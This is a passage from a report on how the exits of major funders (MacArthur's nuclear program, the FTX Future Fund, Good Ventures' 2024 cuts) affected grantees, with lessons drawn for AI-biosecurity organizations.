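Longview's nuclear program has since grown into an important funder, though it probably gives less than the forecast $10 million a year. By 2026 it had four full-time grantmakers and had made more than 50 nuclear grants. Those grants would have had to average about $900,000 each to match the forecast since 2022. That seems unlikely, because the awards in a recent joint round averaged about $450,000 and Longview shared the cost of most of them with other donors.

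### Who else came in

Carnegie, which had funded nuclear work for decades, became the largest private donor after MacArthur left. In April 2025 it announced a group of donors that would review proposals together but decide individually what to fund. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) gives a budget of up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie committed up to $4 million over two years. The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organization PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, had joined by January 2026.

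The consortium's first call for proposals attracted nearly 500 applications. It chose 12, worth $5.44 million in total, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The winners included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a study of how to check whether countries are keeping nuclear weapons out of space, and the Council on Strategic Risks, for talks on the same problem. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total value of promising proposals in that round at more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that amount. A second call closed in May 2026.

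This money replaces only part of MacArthur's. The consortium's whole launch budget, spread over two years, is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur had typically given. Some of it may not be new. Eight of the twenty grants in a recent nuclear round by Carnegie Corporation of New York came through the consortium, and Carnegie might have spent that money on nuclear work anyway. The consortium's first-round awards were also for named projects, whereas MacArthur's most valued final grants were flexible.

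Even so, the field's total may have recovered further than the consortium's size suggests. By Toma's figures, the field would have had about $32 million a year after MacArthur's exit without Longview's $10 million, close to the $30 million in *Updates on the EA Catastrophic Risk Landscape*. Longview estimates about $45 million for 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, private funding fell by about a third and then regained most of the loss within a few years.

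That would make the 2026 total slightly higher than Toma predicted, though the money arrived late and from other donors. The comparison is rough because the estimates may count different grants, and prices have risen by more than a fifth since the years before the exit. Longview Philanthropy itself says that MacArthur's money was "never fully replaced" and that less than half of the $45 million goes to the work most relevant to preventing catastrophe. Longview raises money for such work, so it has an interest in describing a shortage, but it also knows the field's donors well.

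A recovery in 2026 could also come too late for a grantee. MacArthur's payments stopped at the end of 2023, more than a year before the consortium existed and two years before it announced any awards. An AI-biosecurity group could face the same delay even if new donors eventually gave as much as Coefficient Giving does now.

### What happened to the anchor organizations

The best evidence on individual groups is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). ORS Impact again worked with the foundation on the evaluation, and the evaluators held 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half the interviews were with grantees, and the rest were with nuclear experts, other funders and similar outsiders.

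All ten organizations with Preserve grants had tried to raise other money, and nearly half had found some. The evaluators counted replacement funding of any form or amount, so a group that replaced a tenth of its MacArthur grant would count the same as one that replaced all of it. Most of those that had found none used their general support to look for money. Whether or not they had found any, most of the ten worried they could not continue as before. A couple thought their own organization or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident. Most described themselves as anxious but hopeful.

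These groups had the best chance of finding new funding because they were established, MacArthur had chosen them for extra help, and they had flexible grants and up to three years to prepare. More than half still had no replacement funding when the evaluators spoke to them. Most of the 88 organizations that the Big Bet had supported received no such grant and may well have done worse.

The evaluators nevertheless gave the Preserve grants their highest rating, "good progress". That rating is generous if the aim was to secure grantees' finances, but reasonable if it was to provide flexible support and help them start fundraising, which MacArthur did. The last interviews took place in July 2024, about when the final projects were due to end, so the evaluators could not tell how the ten managed without MacArthur.

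A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Their account is anecdotal but plausible, since organizations short of money often protect senior staff and let newer posts lapse. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final funding on bringing women and people of color into the field. AI-biosecurity donors, who also pay to train newcomers, could lose much of that investment if entry-level jobs disappear soon afterward.

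The evaluation does not count closures or layoffs. In June 2022, while MacArthur was still paying its grantees, Toma mentioned one coming merger, between the campaign groups Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb. The two groups may have had reasons to merge other than MacArthur's exit.

MacArthur's staff drew three lessons from the exit. A foundation should make a concrete plan for the end at the start and communicate it clearly. It should involve people working in the field more deeply in its grantmaking strategy. The foundations that remain should keep coordinating. The first lesson fits the early 2021 reflection, in which staff called the strategy "evolving" when the foundation had already decided to leave. It also fits the evaluation's footnote that the program ended earlier than MacArthur had planned. Grantees had known that the Big Bet was time-limited, but its published goals ran to 2025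 and 2030, and few would have prepared for payments to stop in 2023.

### A chance to rebuild, or a loss of expertise

Some people saw the exit as an opportunity. Toma thought the field had changed little since the 1980s and that new donors could support bolder work, including lobbying and mass campaigns. She also thought that some organizations should close, and that donors sometimes kept a favorite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", with too little money to do well and no other funder. She had closed an organization herself and acknowledged that it was hard.

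Persbo and Seyle (2025) are more critical of the field in *Reclaiming Relevance*. They argue that nuclear groups failed to adapt as donors asked for more evidence of impact, and that money is unlikely to return until the field changes its methods as well as its message. The decline they describe began long before MacArthur left. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Both authors work for PAX sapiens, one of the consortium's funders, so grantees have a practical reason to take their view seriously even if they disagree.

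MacArthur's evaluators found some support for this criticism. Most of the established organizations worked separately, the same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. Some grantees themselves hoped a shake-up would help.

The case against leaving, which Toma also made in the same report, is that a field loses experts faster than it can train new ones. She had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain, and warned that rebuilding a field from nothing is much harder than improving an existing one. The loss was made worse by its timing. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the announcement and threatened to use nuclear weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired without a successor in February 2026.

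The two views could both be right, since a field can lose some experts and still improve. But rebuilding takes new money at about the time the old money leaves, and nuclear security did not have it. In 2023 the donor that was supposed to lead the renewal had $500,000 to spend. The people who were supposed to bring new ideas were reportedly among the first to leave. By the time the consortium could fund new work on AI, space and crisis communication, the field had gone two years without MacArthur's payments. Those later grants are some evidence that the field was reshaped, but there is little evidence that the exit itself made it stronger.

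Toma is also more confident about the brain drain than the evidence justifies. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round, which shows that many people still wanted to do nuclear work, although some probably came from other fields or applied because they had few other options. Nobody appears to have tracked how many of the staff at MacArthur's former grantees left. A biosecurity donor planning an exit could collect this data cheaply by recording who works at its grantees before the final payments and checking again two years later.

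## A sudden collapse: the FTX Future Fund

MacArthur's grantees had almost three years to prepare for the end of their funding, while those of the FTX Future Fund had a few days. The fund opened in February 2022, and its team hoped to give away as much as $1 billion that year. In November the whole team resigned, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt. Some grantees never received money they had planned to spend, and others were unsure whether they could keep what they had received.

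### A new donor in a hurry

In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised at least $100 million in grants and investments within the year. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects and listed AI safety and catastrophic biological risks among its interests. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, supplied most of the money, and three of his colleagues also made major contributions.

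By its own count in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It used three methods:

- Open call: anyone could apply during three weeks in February and March. More than 1,700 applications came in, and the fund accepted 69, worth about $27 million.
- Staff grants: the fund's own team chose 25 projects, worth about $73 million.
- Regranting: people outside the fund chose 168 projects, worth about $31 million.

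The fund was most excited about regranting, in which a donor gives selected people budgets to make grants from. The program began with 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff checked each proposed grant mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor came across a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within a day, so he could accept it before a law firm's offer expired.

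Staff reported that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and that without it they would probably have missed most of the projects it funded. These were early judgments by the people running the trial, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The fund planned a fuller review for the autumn, which turned out to be just before it collapsed. By June, regranting had achieved little in biosecurity, with 11 grants totaling about $1 million. The open call had produced 16 biosecurity grants worth $12 million, and staff thought it had found new projects in the field about as well as they had hoped.

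### The biosecurity grants

In about four months, the fund committed $30 million to 30 projects on biological risk and recovery from catastrophe, as much as Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity in all of 2024. The table shows six of the recipients, including one that later turned the money down.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HelixNano | $10 million (investment) | Early trials of a vaccine against all COVID-19 variants |
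| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Hiring key staff for work on DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment |
| MITRE | $485,000 (declined) | Research on bioweapon security |
| 1Day Sooner | $375,000 in two grants | Mainly pandemic preparedness and fair access to vaccines |
| Braden Leach | $175,000 | A law graduate's biosecurity research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| Justin Mares | $140,000 | Research on inactivating viruses with electromagnetic radiation |

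A third of the $30 million was an investment in HelixNano, a vaccine company, so nonprofits received at most about $20 million. The fund also backed better protective equipment at Virginia Tech, sterilization research at the University of Ottawa and a project by the Council on Strategic Risks to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

SecureBio's grant was far smaller than the investment in HelixNano, but it carried a different risk, because a nonprofit that hires people with a new donor's money still has to pay them if the donor disappears. Individuals were also exposed. Nearly half of the fund's 262 awards were for less than $50,000, and many paid for one person's research or training. Few of those people would have had savings or other donors to fall back on.

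### The week of the collapse

The trouble became public on November 2, 2022, when the press reported on a leaked balance sheet showing that the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, were precarious. On November 6, Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's digital token. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. Zhao offered to buy FTX on November 8 and backed out the next day.

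The fund's team resigned on Thursday, November 10. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early on November 11 that the team had left on Thursday, though some later accounts date the resignation to the 11th. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

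On November 11, FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The FTX Foundation, the charity that included the Future Fund, was not among them, but it had lost its source of money. The people who had approved the grants had also gone, so no one remained to answer grantees' questions.

Bloomberg News, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that the fund left about $90 million in promised grants unpaid. The press estimated at the time that the fund had already distributed about $160 million. If both figures are right, more than a third of the promised money never reached grantees.

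Those affected included university researchers, at least 20 of whom had received awards of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received over $13 million in total, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters investigation (ABI, 2023). The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023) reported that one doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out when his funding never came. Grantees with binding agreements could file bankruptcy claims for their unpaid grants, but nobody could tell them whether there would be any money left to pay them.

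### What grantees could have known

At least two organizations had turned the fund down months earlier. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, declined the bioweapons grant the fund offered in May and asked the fund to take it off its website. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million the fund offered in July. It told Bloomberg News that it had decided against the grant during due diligence.

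Neither would say what it had found. They may have seen signs of trouble, or they may have objected to the terms or paperwork. Their decisions show that a grantee could refuse the money, but are weak evidence that outsiders could have detected the fraud.

Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, argued that charities could not have been expected to spot the fraud. Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had all backed FTX, and they had far more money to spend on checks. Barker is probably right about the fraud, but the investors' confidence was less reassuring than it looked, because few crypto companies had audited accounts. White recalls in *Not just one bad apple* that the founder of BlockFi, which had lent FTX companies hundreds of millions of dollars, testified that most crypto balance sheets he received were unaudited.

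The fund's fragility was easier to see. It never disclosed an endowment, and its main donors had all made their money at the same group of companies. Its legal status was also hard to check. A commenter from the University of California, Irvine, wrote under the launch announcement that the university had been unable to confirm that the FTX Foundation was a tax-exempt charity. Staff at two other University of California campuses asked for basic details about the foundation. A new charity can be hard to verify for innocent reasons, and this one had applied for recognition from the US tax authorities.

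Payments could also come from unfamiliar companies. A $25,000 grant to 1Day Sooner in May came from North Dimension, which later appeared in the bankruptcy filing. A grantee could have asked which entity would pay and whether that entity already held the full amount. The answers might have led some grantees to hire more slowly or ask for the whole grant up front, though they would not have exposed a crime. A small group with few other offers would have found it much harder to refuse the money.

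### How a clawback works

A clawback is a legal demand that a recipient return money already paid. FTX's new managers had a duty to collect what they could for its creditors, many of them customers whose deposits were gone. That could include money FTX had given away, and US bankruptcy law offered two main ways to recover it.

One rule applies to payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. Lawyers call these payments preferences. The rule stops a failing company from paying a few favored creditors while the rest get nothing. A charity with a signed grant agreement can look like one of those creditors, since FTX arguably owed it the money. The law presumes the company was insolvent during those 90 days. The charity can try to disprove that, or argue that it gave new value in return or that the payment was part of the company's routine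 business.

Older payments are open to fraudulent-transfer claims, which reach back two years under federal bankruptcy law. The recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. The estate (the legal body that holds a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors) can argue either that the company was trying to put money out of creditors' reach, or that it was insolvent when it paid and received too little in return. According to White, the FTX estate argued in a later case against Binance that the company had been insolvent by early 2021. If so, FTX was insolvent throughout the Future Fund's existence.

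A charity that acted in good faith can therefore still face a demand to return its grant, because good faith mainly protects people who gave fair value for the money. A researcher paid from a nonprofit's grant is fairly safe, having given work in exchange. The nonprofit itself gave FTX nothing that creditors could sell, however useful its pandemic research was. It could argue that its work improved FTX's reputation, but that would be hard to argue after the fraud came out.

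The estate's case against charities was more sympathetic because of where the money came from. In June 2023, after a forensic review, the estate reported that FTX had clearly used customer deposits to help pay for some charitable donations, as quoted by The Daily Hodl (2023), a crypto news site.

A grantee's defenses also depended on the route its grant had taken. Some grantees had received money directly from bankrupt companies, including Alameda and North Dimension. Others had received it from the FTX Foundation, which had not filed for bankruptcy. This second group had somewhat better defenses, because an estate faces stricter rules when it pursues money that has passed through an intermediary. AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (January 2023) noted that the gifts had come through many sources and agreements that were hard to tally.

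### Money that grantees were afraid to spend

A nonprofit could suffer much of the harm of a clawback before anyone demanded the money back. 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 from the fund in August. In November it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to, because it did not know whether it would have to return it. If it spent the grant, it might later have to repay the estate out of other income, so it could no longer count on the grant to keep operating.

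Returning the money at once was not simple either. FTX announced a process for voluntary returns in December 2022, but a grantee that returned money without a signed release from further claims could still face a demand. In early February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month. The notice did not mention the Future Fund, and The Deep Dive reported that no grantee had yet received a formal demand letter. Many groups had to pay lawyers or wait.

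The uncertainty also made it harder to raise replacement money. New donors may hesitate if their gifts could end up with FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several projects in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. It told supporters that its settlement would let its projects raise money without fear that new donations would go to the FTX estate.

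### What the estate recovered

Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that its British and American organizations together paid the estate $26,786,503 in the settlement, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money came either from FTX itself or from donors who knew about and supported this use. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also settled and returned all its FTX funds.

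By May 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The figure comes from a court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Open Philanthropy's legal team. It covers donations by the whole FTX group, not just the Future Fund, and the group had made more than 1,200 donations. The estate began with the largest and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. Even so, many people and groups with grants under $50,000 had received letters.

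Charities contributed little to repaying FTX's creditors. By June 2023, the estate had recovered about $7 billion in liquid assets, a hundred times what it had collected from nonprofits by a year after that. On January 31, 2024, FTX's lawyers told a bankruptcy judge that they expected to pay creditors in full but did not guarantee it, according to The New York Times. The prospect of full repayment weakened the moral argument for taking money from charities, but it did not cancel the estate's legal claims.

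The estate also sued some recipients. Its case against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, concerned six payments between March and October 2022, three within the 90-day period and three before it. The estate filed more than thirty further lawsuits over a few days in November 2024, as the legal deadline approached. White lists several political groups among the targets, including One Nation, a conservative nonprofit that had received $15.5 million.

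The FTX estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue grantees for their grant money, and sending a letter demanding it did not extend the deadline. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained in January 2025 that most US grantees whom the estate had not sued by the deadline were probably safe. The exceptions were grantees who had signed agreements to extend the deadline and possibly some outside the United States, where other time limits may apply. One person who had kept a small grant then gave all of it to global health and poverty charities, so neither FTX's creditors nor the original project got that money.

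### Open Philanthropy's emergency funding

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement money if they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the part of the effective altruism community concerned with the long-term future. Groups could apply if they had never received their promised grants, or if they wanted to return or set aside money they did have. People affected in other ways, such as those expecting a regrant, could also apply. The form was short and asked applicants to reuse their old Future Fund applications. Open Philanthropy promised to prioritize urgent cases that looked strong.

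This gave biosecurity groups a real chance of funding, but Open Philanthropy did not promise to pay what FTX had owed. It intended to judge applicants by the same standard as its other grantees in these areas, and it expected that standard to rise. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, although it would consider the benefits of stability. A project that lost its FTX grant through no fault of its own could therefore be rejected under a stricter standard than the one it had originally met.

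The call did not cover other fields in general, though Open Philanthropy contacted some global health and animal welfare grantees separately. It also left out nuclear security, where Longview had just lost most of its expected budget.

Open Philanthropy also did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. A reader had suggested that this might be cheap and would let people keep working without worrying about repayment. Another pointed out that insurance could make lawsuits more likely, because a charity with a rich backer is more worth suing. Open Philanthropy gave no detailed reasons for its decision but encouraged worried grantees to apply anyway.

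It is hard to say how many organizations the program saved. Five months later, a commenter on the announcement asked how many grants Open Philanthropy had made and for how much, but nobody replied. Later grants cannot settle the question either. For example, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* describes a three-year grant slightly larger than SecureBio's Future Fund award. But Open Philanthropy did not call it emergency money, and might have made the grant even if FTX had survived.

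### One large donor again

The Future Fund had given biosecurity groups a second large donor to approach. After it collapsed, the grantees that Open Philanthropy took on moved from FTX's money to Good Ventures' money, though some may already have had Open Philanthropy grants. Groups that it rejected had to find smaller donors, shrink or close. As a result, Open Philanthropy paid for a larger share of the work that continued.

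The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had never been fully independent. Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, had come from Open Philanthropy, and the fund thanked colleagues there for their help. Most of the promising applications in its open call came from people already working in its areas or in effective altruism. A proposal that one funder disliked might well have fared badly with the other. Regranting was partly an attempt to correct for this, since it let people with different views and contacts choose projects.

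Even so, the money came from separate fortunes, and each fund could make its own decisions. Open Philanthropy would have been wrong to withhold help just to avoid becoming more important, because many grantees had no better offer. But its help could not replace the second donor, because a biosecurity group that it turned down in 2023 could no longer ask the Future Fund.

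## A narrower list of causes: Good Ventures in 2024

In June 2024, nineteen months after FTX collapsed, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", meaning particular lines of work within its larger programs. Good Ventures funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. It had plenty of money, planned to give more in total and kept biosecurity as a program. The cuts still matter to AI-biosecurity groups because they show that their largest donor may stop funding a line of work when it loses interest.

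### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures said the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. No whole program would end, but by default the foundation would add no new causes in the near term. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected. It apologized for any harm to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

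Good Ventures did not give a dollar figure for the cuts, but Open Philanthropy's figures allow a rough upper limit. Its review of 2024 said other donors provided about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed, and it has since put their total at more than $100 million. This implies that Good Ventures supplied very roughly $570 million that year, and that the cuts came to less than about $30 million. That limit is a small part of Good Ventures' budget, but it equals everything the biosecurity fund gave that year.

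### The stated reasons, and what Moskovitz added

Good Ventures gave two reasons for narrowing its list of causes. It had expanded quickly, and each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than planned. It also wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. The announcement did not mention reputation.

Moskovitz explained more in a long online discussion with grantees and other readers. He wrote that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed the same of everything else a donor needs, including attention, political influence and the capacity to handle stress. He said they had therefore cut funding where they had "low conviction" and saw the "highest pain potential".

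Two of his examples show how he weighed his conviction about a cause against the burden of supporting it. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. His political work in the United States made him anxious about retribution, but he continued because he believed in the work.

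Reputation was one of Moskovitz's concerns. He feared that research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, would make people think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious. But he objected when readers reduced his reasons to public relations, and called the term "PR risk" too narrow. He also felt responsible for the effects of his funding. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Although Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, people in the city saw him as a backer.

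Some grantees thought the official explanation was too polite. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong, guessed that "limited capacity" mostly meant that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Habryka had lost funding and was a harsh critic of Open Philanthropy, so he was not neutral. But Moskovitz accepted part of the description, writing that he could not know every grantee and that the cuts had to be broad to solve the problem.

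The two accounts are consistent, since both include a lack of conviction among the causes. The later account is more useful to a grantee because it shows that a group could do good work, cost little and still lose its funding for being tiring to defend.

### Which causes lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list. Moskovitz said he was deliberately withholding details because each one gave people more to argue with. That may have spared him some trouble, but it made it harder for other donors to find the gaps that Good Ventures hoped they would fill.

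Most of what is known comes from grantees. Several described their losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, an online request for information posted a few months after the announcement. Their answers and the earlier discussion point to four areas:

- Wild animals: research on the welfare of animals that live outside farms and homes.
- Farmed invertebrates: work on the welfare of shrimp and insects.
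- Digital minds: a possible new program that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.
- The rationality community: a network of people interested in better reasoning, including Lightcone.

Leaf, which runs programs for high-school students, said Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at minors, though that may have been a separate decision. None of the grantees who answered worked mainly on biosecurity.

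The farm animal program's total budget reportedly stayed the same, so the money withdrawn from shrimp and insects could go to other farm animals.

### Rethink Priorities and the Navigation Fund

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research group that studies animal welfare, global health, AI and other subjects. It reported that Good Ventures' funding in the two animal areas it was leaving had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The group also believed it had lost significant funding for research on digital minds, and had raised some replacement money but nothing long-term.

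It is less clear what funding the group lost for wild animal work. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, a post from the research nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, says that Rethink Priorities' wild animal program had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for that work. Both accounts could be accurate if most of the earlier support was for work on invertebrates and the wild animal program lost only a possible future grant.

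The Navigation Fund also made a non-binding commitment to support, through the end of 2026, all recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program could no longer fund. The table shows how five organizations viewed this replacement funding in late 2024.

| Organization | Support at risk | Replacement | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | $2 million a year, about half its budget, until June 2026 | About $1 million for the rest of 2026 | Funding from 2027 |
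| New York University's wild animal program | A grant running to August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for 18 months | Plans for growth |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80 to 90 percent of its funding, until the end of 2025 | About one year of support | Funding from 2027 |
| Rethink Priorities | Sum not given | Insect work through 2026 | Other invertebrate and wild animal work |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Grants to scientists who study insect welfare | Part of the lost money | The rest |

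The money could be replaced partly because the sums were small. Wild Animal Initiative thought that matching Open Philanthropy in its field would take a little over $3 million a year, and it knew of only one other funder with that much money and some interest in the work. Timing helped even more, because Open Philanthropy's existing grants continued, giving Wild Animal Initiative about two years between the announcement and its last payment. The Navigation Fund had to cover only the final six months of 2026. It could probably also decide faster because Open Philanthropy had already investigated these groups.

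The replacement money kept existing organizations running but did little to help the field grow. Wild Animal Initiative had hoped Open Philanthropy would support new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception and a research consortium of several universities. The Navigation Fund did not plan to make any more grants for wild animals until at least 2027.

Wild Animal Initiative expected to shrink even with the new money, because it did not want to depend on one funder again. Its most likely plan was to cut its budget by 40 percent, to about $2.4 million a year. It would keep most or all of its staff but give academic researchers 50 to 80 percent less, so scientists who had never dealt with Good Ventures would lose their grants.

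A year later, Rethink Priorities was raising money for a core 2026 budget of $7.5 million and said it could use at least $9.3 million. Its new projects included a Neglected Animals Project Fund and an initiative on AI cognition. The organization had survived, helped by its range of subjects, but its overall budget does not show whether the invertebrate and wild animal projects continued at their old size. The Navigation Fund was due to decide in late 2026 whether to keep supporting the groups it had rescued, so the replacement funding had not yet come up for its first renewal.

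### When staff and donor disagree

Because Open Philanthropy's staff only recommended grants, Good Ventures could decline one for any reason. If no other donor wanted to fund it, the cause went unfunded even if the staff still thought it was among their best options.

Formally, Good Ventures had always had the final say on grants. In the early days, staff emailed Tuna for approval. Staff later gained more freedom, and grantees could easily forget that the staff didn't make the final decision. By 2024 Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved again. Good Ventures stressed that the decision to cut was its own, not the staff's, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving valuable opportunities unfunded.

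Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said staff would also set a higher bar from then on for any grant likely to use up Good Ventures' limited attention. A program officer could therefore reject a proposal before Moskovitz or Tuna saw it, because the officer expected it to be troublesome. The applicant would find it hard to tell whether that was the reason or whether the officer thought the work was weak.

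A donor who will take the blame for a grant can fairly refuse to make it, and he may be a poor supporter of work he does not believe in. But grantees may then start avoiding any conclusion they think the donor would dislike. Habryka warned of this, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, though he had not intended one. The risk is real for research groups because their findings are worth little if fear of losing funding shapes them.

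Other donors would weaken the veto. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from a lack of other funders, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Berger called the dependence on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes, and invited other donors to fund work on digital minds.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, more proposals on right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller subjects, such as research on the long-term future. The update did not restore funding for work on wild animals or invertebrates. It gave some support to grantees who had complained that politics affected what Open Philanthropy could fund, but it did not prove their stronger claim that conservative work was entirely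 excluded.

Good Ventures partly changed its mind within 16 months. But a small group may have laid off its researchers by then, and it would have found no reason to wait in the 2024 announcement.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy had stayed separate from Good Ventures partly so that it could one day advise other donors, and Berger said that the 2024 cuts led it to invest in that work sooner. On November 18, 2025, it became Coefficient Giving and turned its programs into funds that any large donor could support. Coefficient Giving (2025) invited donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and offered to build separate lists of grants for donors in fields that especially needed more funders.

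Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Their share of total giving rose from 15 percent to roughly a fifth in 2025, when the total passed $1 billion. The team that works with donors grew from two people to ten. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), a university center that studies philanthropy, that more donors were "joining all the time".

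Little of this money has clearly reached biosecurity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Coefficient Giving's first pooled fund, which fights lead poisoning, raised $125 million, including money from Good Ventures. A second fund, for economic growth and scientific progress, began with $120 million. A $165 million fund announced in September 2026 is for health services in poorer countries. These donors chose particular causes, so a biosecurity group cannot count on their gifts to replace lost Good Ventures funding.

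The organization warns against treating its different donors' money as interchangeable. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that how it divided its grants among causes reflected its leaders' unconstrained preferences less than before. A grantee now needs to know whose money funds its grant, as well as whether the program officer likes its work. Berger also wrote in his letter that working with more donors could tempt Coefficient Giving to become more cautious. More donors would make an ordinary program safer, but an unusual project might struggle if the staff worried about offending any of them.

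### How far this applies to AI-biosecurity

A growing program can still drop a line of work, even if Good Ventures' leaders don't think the work has failed. A cut of just under 10 percent of the biosecurity fund's giving so far in 2026 would be about $15 million, more than three times SecureBio's general support.

AI-biosecurity currently looks safer than the causes Good Ventures dropped. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of his attention, and biosecurity grants have grown quickly since then. Some of the work could still become tiring to defend. A policy group that campaigns for AI regulation makes political enemies, and a group that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge may be accused of spreading it. Moskovitz's political giving suggests that he will accept this kind of opposition while he believes in the work. A grantee should watch for signs that he is losing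 conviction at least as closely as it watches for bad press.

Recent changes in grantmaking do not remove this risk, because Good Ventures still owns most of the money. Coefficient Giving says a typical AI safety or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This gives staff more freedom and gets money out faster.

The case doesn't show what would happen in a full withdrawal, because Good Ventures was increasing its giving throughout. GiveWell (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. Nobody has seen how Tuna and Moskovitz would divide a shrinking budget, or how much notice they would give if they had to cut biosecurity. They intend to spend most of their wealth within their lifetimes, so their support will eventually end even if they never lose interest.

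The replacement money is also a weak precedent for biosecurity. One new foundation could afford to keep a few animal welfare groups going for six to eighteen months after their old grants ended, but doing the same for biosecurity would take a far larger donor.

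## How long an organization lasts when its main funder leaves

How long a grantee can carry on after a funder leaves depends on how much notice it had, its savings, and the share of its income that came from that funder. The animal welfare groups that Good Ventures dropped had far more notice than FTX's grantees.

A hypothetical organization spends $6 million a year, and three donors cover 70, 20 and 10 percent of this. It also has $2 million in free reserves, meaning savings it may spend on anything.

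### Concentration and runway

The usual measure of dependence is the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, which economists first used to study how far a few countries or companies dominate a market. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, trace its use for nonprofits to 1991. To calculate it, square each donor's share of income and add the results:

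0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

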